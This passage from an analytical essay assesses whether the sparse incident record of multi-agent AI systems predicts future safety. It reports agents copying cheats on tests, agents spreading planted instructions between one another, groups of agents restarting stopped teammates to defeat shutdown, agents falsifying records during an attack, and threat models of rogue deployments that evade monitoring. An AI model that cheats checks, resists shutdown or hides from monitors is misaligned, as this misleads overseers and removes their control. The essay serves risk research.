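Some of Vaid's results are much more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. By the rule of three, its chance of cheating in this set-up is probably below 4%. This doesn't show that Claude models in general are immune, because in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

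Agents also cheated less when they lost their memory of what they had seen. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The experiment is less conclusive than the number of agents suggests. As a test of whether cheating spreads through a large network, it is closer to two trials than to thousands,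 and the two had opposite results.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but the condition that triggers cheating, a task that seems impossible to complete honestly, also occurs outside these experiments. About a fifth of OpenAI's hacking tasks had defeated all its models, so agents there may have faced this condition in up to a fifth of tasks. AISI's misconfigured tasks also led some agents to think that honest work could not succeed. Everyday programming probably involves far fewer impossible tasks, which would help explain why coding teams have reported so little trouble.

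### Ideas that mostly failed to spread

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether a belief or an instruction could spread from agent to agent. They gave the idea to one agent, told it to convert others, and counted how many adopted the idea. To make the test demanding, they had an AI model write variations of the messages, kept those that spread best, and had the model vary them again.

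In one experiment with a team of six coding agents, the idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. Even when the idea of AI dominance spread, the agents rarely did anything dangerous as a result.

In another experiment, agents met in pairs and then forgot the conversation, keeping only what they had written in their files. The messages told agents to do something, such as advertise a digital coin or run an unknown installation script, and to pass the message on. If an infected agent has a chance p of infecting each agent it meets, and meets k agents, then on average it infects

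p × k

others. The infection grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Agents that had copied the message into the file holding their basic instructions infected 55% of the agents they met, so two meetings each would have been enough for it to grow. Agents that had saved it in some other file infected only 17%, and would have needed about six meetings.

GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of AI dominance, but it was about as likely as Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick up these instructions. A model's resistance to one message is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

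Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to breed messages that would get past the warning but failed. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the message. When p is close to zero, an infection dies out no matter how many agents meet.

The messages also mostly failed in a setting closer to the real world. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, and tried to breed messages that would spread through its posts. Agents there were more suspicious, and other posts diluted the message. The researchers had moderate success only on Gemini 3 Flash, with a script that overwrote an agent's files when the agent ran it, much like an ordinary computer virus. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such messages, but none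 had been very successful.

The experiments suggest that the hostile messages on Moltbook failed because agents on such a site are hard to infect. The conditions that trigger cascades did arise there, so this finding strengthens the case that Moltbook's record is reassuring about them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now.

Anderson's alternative reading is that realistic ideas are hard to produce in a laboratory. Agents may resist a sermon about whales but accept a tip that helps with a task they are stuck on. The methods that spread on OpenAI's message board and the cheats in Vaid's experiments both helped agents with their tasks. If Anderson is right, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured the spread of propaganda, which may be easier to stop than the spread of useful shortcuts.

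Vaid's results partly fit this reading. In one experiment, a teammate's cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But when the automatic check had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Warnings worked well against useful cheats too, unless something else suggested that cheating was allowed.

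General reminders seem to do less than specific warnings. All the agents in Vaid's experiments had instructions not to cheat. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents drifted towards anti-social behaviour as they interacted, and that repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse. Another technique, which reinforces traits the model already has, reduced it. A company that wants to protect its agents with a warning therefore needs to know roughly what to warn them about.

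### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Researchers who study failures naturally choose situations in which they expect agents to fail. A high failure rate in such a situation doesn't show that agents fail often in general, and adding up striking experiments would greatly exaggerate the risk. But staging can also lead to an underestimate. There are many triggering conditions, so the full incident rate is a sum:

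incident rate = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …

Here each q is how often one condition arises, and the matching p is the chance of failure when it does. Experiments can estimate p only for conditions that someone thought of testing. Apparently no one had thought of testing the improvised message board at OpenAI, so it was missing from the sum until it caused the largest incident on record.

Most of these experiments also used copies of a single model. Mixed groups might fail less, because their members would not all make the same mistake, or they might fail in other ways. Some evidence comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents from different companies work together on open-ended goals. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. While working to reduce poverty, the agents built a tool to check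 whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined. The agents recorded the reply as a sign of approval. By the end they were telling other organisations that Heifer's staff were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

Nobody had planted that claim, and the agents came from more than one company, but the error still grew as it passed through their shared notes. Kozobarich stresses that the Village is not a controlled experiment, so it can't supply a failure rate. Still, this case makes it hard to blame the laboratory failures entirely on the use of identical agents. Copies of one model also work together outside the laboratory, as they did on OpenAI's July message board.

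Selective publication is a bigger problem for some results than others. Anthropic gives the flooded job queue as an example and does not say how many runs went smoothly. Its figures for agents with incompatible instructions are more reliable because they cover all 120 runs for each model. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and main measure of each experiment before running it, which makes disappointing results harder to drop. Vaid also reported the problem on which no agent cheated. Companies also have a reason to hold back results that make their products look bad, so it is unclear whether published experiments overstate or understate the danger on balance.

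The models may also have realised that they were in an experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs that the model can recognise tests and reasons about how its answers will be graded, with only modest effects on its behaviour. Recognising a test could bias the results in either direction. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual, but one that takes a vending contest for a game might collude as part of the game, even if it would never fix real prices. An agent that recognises a test can still do harm, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested.

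Even after generous allowance for all this, the experiments show that many agents cope badly when their goals clash or they have a chance to cheat, so good behavior in those situations can't explain the short record of incidents. If such failures are rare in the field, either those situations are rare there or people are missing the failures.

In the earlier example, the coding teams' clean record put the upper bound at about 3 serious incidents in 100 million handovers. If incompatible instructions led to serious damage half the time, agents could have received such instructions in at most about 6 in 100 million handovers. The clean record would then reflect how carefully programmers divide up the work, and would provide very little evidence about what the agents do when someone divides it badly.

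A company can measure the chance of failure for its own agents before it connects them to anyone else's. It could have its purchasing agent negotiate repeatedly with a simulated sales agent, with some runs designed to lead both agents into a bad deal. If 300 of those runs produced no failure, the rule of three would put the chance of failure under those conditions at no more than about 1% for that version of the model. The company would still have to guess how often those conditions will arise with a real supplier's agent.

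## Whether future interaction will resemble the present

The fourth premise of the argument from scarcity, that future interaction will resemble present interaction, is doubtful. There will probably be more agents, with more links to one another. They will also be more capable, and people will trust them with more important work. A company that tests its purchasing agent against a simulated supplier learns only about today's agents, connected as they are today.

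The past record of incidents can still inform forecasts if future interaction differs somewhat from the present. If risk grows in proportion to the number of agents, a forecaster can scale up the record. The record is a worse guide if risk grows faster than that, and may be no guide at all if risk stays low up to some threshold and then jumps.

### More agents

Meta released Muse, a system for running agents, in September 2026. It quickly reached over four million users, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Suppose each user's agent started one interaction a day with another person's agent, and one interaction in a million caused serious harm. There would be about four serious incidents a day, or about 40 with ten times as many users. A forecaster who had measured the rate among the first users would get the later total roughly right.

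Risk can grow faster where any agent can reach any other, because it may then depend on the number of possible pairs. This growth is still steady, and someone who knows which agents can reach each other can allow for it. Thresholds, which come mainly from the links between agents, are harder to allow for.

### When one failure brings down others

Let R be the average number of further agents that one failing agent brings down. Those agents bring down R² more on average, and so on, so the average size of a cascade, including the first failure, is

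1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. At R = 0.5, the average cascade involves two agents, and at R = 0.9 it involves ten. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can grow until it runs out of agents or someone stops it.

Even then, many failures come to nothing. In the standard model, the number of agents that each failure brings down follows a Poisson distribution, so it brings down none with probability e^(−R). Let q be the chance that a cascade dies out by itself. This happens only if every branch of it dies out, which gives

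q = e^(−R(1 − q))

At R = 1.5, a single failure has about a 58% chance of starting a cascade that does not die out by itself.

R is p × k, where p is the chance that a contact passes the failure on and k is the number of contacts. This formula comes from the experiments on ideas that spread between agents. The table assumes that p is one in ten.

| Contacts per agent | R | Average number of agents that fail | Chance that a cascade does not die out |
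|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 5 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0% |
| 11 | 1.1 | No natural limit | 18% |
| 15 | 1.5 | No natural limit | 58% |

In a company whose agents each have five contacts, a failure would usually stop after one or two agents. If one upgrade then gave each agent fifteen contacts, most failures would start a cascade that would not stop on its own, even though no agent had become less reliable.

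Adding links to a network can make large cascades of failure less likely. In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts analysed networks in which a member fails only when a certain share of its neighbours have failed. If that share is 18%, one failed neighbour is enough to bring down a member with five neighbours (20%), but not one with six (about 17%). In random networks with this threshold, a single failure could set off a very large cascade only if members had between about one and six links on average. With fewer links, the network was too fragmented for a failure to travel far, and with more, most members had too many working neighbours for one failure to bring them down. Just below the upper limit, large cascades were very rare, but when they happened they spread to almost the whole network.

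Economists have found the same pattern in models of banks that lend to one another. Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia showed in 2010 that more links can make contagion rarer but far more widespread when it occurs. In 2015 Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed that dense links protect banks against small shocks, because many lenders share each loss, but spread the damage once a shock passes a certain size. A densely linked system can therefore absorb small failures for years and still be vulnerable to a very large one.

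The right model for AI agents depends on the type of failure. A stolen password or a malicious script needs only one contact to spread, so extra links between agents increase the risk. An agent that gives in once its colleagues agree, as in Anthropic's hiring experiment, is closer to Watts's model, and additional honest colleagues would help it resist.

### Small cascades as a warning

A defender of the argument from scarcity has a good reply to all this, which is that people can measure R while it is still below 1. In any set of finished cascades, another agent brought down every agent except the first in each cascade. So

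R ≈ 1 − (number of cascades ÷ total number of failures)

If 100 cascades involve 125 agents in all, R is about 0.2. If 100 cascades the following year involve 200 agents, R is about 0.5, and the sampling error is only about 0.1 either way. A company that saw this rise could remove some links between agents before R reached 1. With only five cascades involving ten agents, R could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the method needs many small failures and works poorly when the record is almost empty.

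The method also works only if people recognise cascades. If they record the second year's 200 failures as 200 separate faults, the formula gives an R of zero. This is an easy mistake when the agents belong to different firms.

Another weakness is that R differs between kinds of failure. Ordinary bugs might have an R of 0.2, and a trick that helps agents with a task they are stuck on an R of 3. A company that had seen only the bugs would think it was far from the threshold, and would not find out about the trick until it spread.

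R can also rise suddenly. OpenAI's July message board gave each agent that found it about 1,200 contacts within days, so staff could not have watched R rise gradually from 0.5 to 0.9. The earlier board was a different kind of warning, but staff did not recognize its importance.

If cascades do start, someone may be able to stop them. Circuit breakers in financial markets work partly by cutting links for a few minutes, and an AI company can switch off its own agents. That is harder with models that anyone can download, because no single company could switch off every copy. Matias and Zhang point to June 2026 research from the University of Toronto showing that such models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

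### Many failures from one cause

Agents can also fail together without being linked. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, which makes an average of ten failures a day. If they fail independently, about ten will fail on a typical day, and the company will know about the problem within a week. If they all fail from the same cause, all 1,000 will fail on about one day in 100, and none will fail on the other days.

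If failures have a common cause, the company has about a 50% chance of getting through its first ten weeks without one. By then it will have recorded 70,000 agent-days. Someone who treated these as independent trials and applied the rule of three would conclude that each agent's daily risk was at most about one in 23,000, when it was one in 100.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists this danger as "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses. It can defeat the usual safeguard of having one agent check another. If an agent makes a serious error in 5% of its jobs and a checker misses 5% of those errors, one job in 400 ends with an undetected error. But if the checker runs on the same model and shares the weakness behind the errors, it may miss nearly all of them, and the figure could approach one in 20.

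In August 2026, Anderson argued that the attack on Hugging Face should make people more worried about "sudden turns", in which many agents start to misbehave at about the same time. Much of the earlier work on AI risk concerned an agent that secretly pursues one bad goal in every situation. A task they could not complete honestly was enough to make many of OpenAI's agents misbehave, even without such a goal.

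Anderson describes two ways this could happen on a larger scale. In a cascade, bad ideas or habits pass from agent to agent. In a correlated failure, something in a shared part of the agents' surroundings, such as an AI company's main code repository or a popular website, triggers the same misbehaviour in all of them. A safety argument that rests only on evidence that models have no consistent hidden goals would not rule out correlated failures.

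As more agents share a model, correlated failures need not become more frequent, but each one will involve more agents. The number of incidents a year could stay flat while the damage grows. Anderson recommends always monitoring agents with a different model from the one they run on, ideally one from a different family. Vaid's experiments give this some support, since Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the kind of cheating that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna agents. Anderson acknowledges that it is still unclear how strongly failures would correlate across different models.

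### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Companies mostly test agents one at a time, but Anderson argues that a group of safe agents need not be safe, because a group can lack a good property that all its members have, and can have a dangerous ability that none of them has.

One example is corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown by people. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents which are corrigible individually can be incorrigible as a group. Suppose every agent in a team stops when a person tells it to, but also restarts any teammate that has stopped so that the work gets done. Each agent obeys, but a person who switches them off one at a time will never finish because the agents still running restart the others.

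Monitoring can fail in a similar way, as it did in the Chinese spying campaign. Anderson adds that Makins and colleagues demonstrated the general problem that a monitor following each agent separately fails when someone has split up a harmful task. As far as Anderson knows, all current monitoring follows each agent separately.

A group of agents might gain an ability its members lack. For example, suppose a plan has 20 steps and an agent has a 50% chance of getting each one right. An agent with one try at each step completes the plan about once in a million attempts. If ten agents try every step independently and share whatever works, they complete it about 98% of the time.

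This exaggerates the advantage of a group, because one agent with ten tries at every step would do as well, only more slowly. Anderson cites a consistent result from Anthropic, in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents did with the same amount of computation. Copies of one model may also get stuck at the same step. But Anderson thinks groups have a larger advantage in real attacks, where they can do more before the defenders respond and one agent can tell another what to look for.

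The argument shows that testing single agents is not enough, but it doesn't show that groups are generally worse than their members. Companies have two people sign large payments because a pair can be more reliable than either person alone. Agents can also help each other. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete a harmful message. For premise 4, the important point is that safety depends on how a group is put together. Years of good behaviour by small coding teams don't show that a group with a different structure will be safe, even if it uses the same agents.

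The agents will also change, because companies increasingly train them to work together. OpenAI believes that training agents to act as subagents was an important reason they deferred to one another in July. Anderson expects more training of this kind and warns that rewarding a whole team could encourage collusion, while rewarding agents for beating each other could encourage conflict.

### Low risk because of limited ability

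Whether present AI agents are safe because they behave well or because they can't do much harm matters a great deal for premise 4. Either could explain the scarcity of incidents, but if the agents are safe only because they lack the ability to do harm, their record will be a poor guide once they gain it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that people did not intend) and concludes that the risk is low. It argues first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Its other claims concern the models' goals and Anthropic's safeguards.

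In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

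The review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. The review also covers catastrophes caused by misaligned models in general, not multi-agent incidents in particular. Even so, if limited ability keeps the largest risks low, the safe record so far cannot be extended to more capable agents.

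Those limits are shrinking. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

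Steady improvement in agents' abilities can produce a sudden change in what they accomplish. In the plan with 20 steps, a lone agent that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about 1% of the time. At 95% a step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Someone who counted only completed plans would see almost none for a long time and then a great many. Measuring how far agents get before failing would show the change coming, which is a good reason to record failed attempts as well as harm. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own assessment, that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

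Anderson expects more capable agents to form groups around more ambitious goals. Agents look for help when they are stuck, as OpenAI's agents did, and more capable agents will get stuck mainly on harder problems. The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence for this, because the agents' goal stayed modest.

Hammond and colleagues argue that as AI agents become more capable, they will miscoordinate less but may engage in more conflict and collusion. If that is right, a fall in everyday accidents will not be evidence that rarer, deliberate incidents are also becoming less likely.

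### Higher stakes

Incidents can become more severe even if agents fail no more often. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible. If people trusted agents with more important work and that share rose to 8%, the same rate of mistakes would produce ten times as many irreversible ones.

Damage can also grow out of proportion to an error once the error passes a threshold. Suppose a power grid keeps 10% of its capacity in reserve, and AI agents decide when millions of home batteries and electric cars charge. A shared mistake that raises demand by 5% costs a little money, but one that raises it by 15% could cut off the electricity. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through a scenario about such a grid, with agents that trade electricity and all follow the same signals, agents that collude tacitly, and agents that develop their own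 ways of communicating. The scenario was built to identify possible risks, so it doesn't show how likely any of them is.

People usually take more care when the stakes are higher, which makes failures less likely. A grid operator will test agents more thoroughly than a programmer tidying up code, and will probably keep people in charge for longer. How far this care offsets the greater damage that failures could cause depends on whether operators learn about them early enough to act.

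### Whether there will be another clear warning

Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, doubts that people will get another warning as clear before it is too late. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, yet the investigators discovered the falsified records only on the second-to-last day of their investigation. Agents that set out to fool people could hide much better, and AI companies could play down what they find.

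Cotra's larger fear is a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company but outside its control. Such a group could weaken the monitoring and draw in newer models as they appear, becoming steadily harder to find. In late August 2026, she thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to set one up within six months, but she does not predict that they will have taken over a company by then.

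Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, draw a different lesson from the same events. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Kapoor and Narayanan think this supports their view that AI develops in visible steps, which leave time to respond. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with agents' abilities if companies and governments invest enough in it.

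They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The July attack resulted from the very things they misjudged, so their optimism about the next few years deserves some caution. But Cotra also misjudged the incident, and nobody has a long record of good forecasts in this area.

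Both sides agree that there has been a warning. They disagree about whether agents will become good at hiding what they do before they can do great harm, and about how well companies will respond in the meantime. Gradual progress doesn't settle this, because a small change in the agents can greatly change how far failures spread. If R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, rises smoothly from 0.9 to 1.1, cascades that used to stop after an average of ten failures may not stop.

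Some evidence supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, run after the company learned that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. If agents had been secretly doing much worse things, a search this large would have had a fair chance of finding some sign of it.

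The same search also raises doubts about how reliably such incidents are detected. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents. It took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. In the larger search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so a model from the family being investigated did much of the checking.

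Companies have responded to the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes made in the month after the company disclosed the first three incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, for the second time since July. Pausing is expensive, so a pause is better evidence of a real response than a promise. According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, far more than the public had heard about.

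But a warning does not guarantee an adequate response, and *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* criticises the hope that smaller disasters will rescue AI safety. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to two habits of its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had already described both in documents about earlier models, so there were small signs first, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, but the incidents still happened.

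Defences have also improved unevenly. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to contain agents after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Greenblatt, another of the July investigators, came away thinking there are no good methods for overseeing swarms of agents.

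Future observations could favour one side or the other.

| What to watch | Favours Kapoor and Narayanan | Favours Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Time from incident to discovery | It shrinks from weeks to hours | It stays long or grows |
| How incidents come to light | Companies' own monitoring catches them | Outsiders find them, or staff do so by accident |
| Searches of old records | They find nothing worse than what is already public | They uncover a large incident that agents had hidden |
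| Agents' attempts at concealment | Crude and aimed at automated scorers | Skilful and aimed at people |
| Order of events | Smaller failures of the same kind come before each serious one | A serious failure comes with no smaller ones on record |

The table leaves out a year without incidents because it would favour neither side. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect such a year if defences improved, and Cotra would expect one if agents had learned to hide. Companies can help to distinguish these explanations by staging incidents. They could instruct some agents to misbehave in harmless ways, without alerting the staff or configuring the software that monitors them, and count how many incidents the monitoring catches. If it caught 95 of 100, a year without real incidents would be good evidence of safety, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour that were staged. It would be much weaker evidence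 if monitoring caught only 30.
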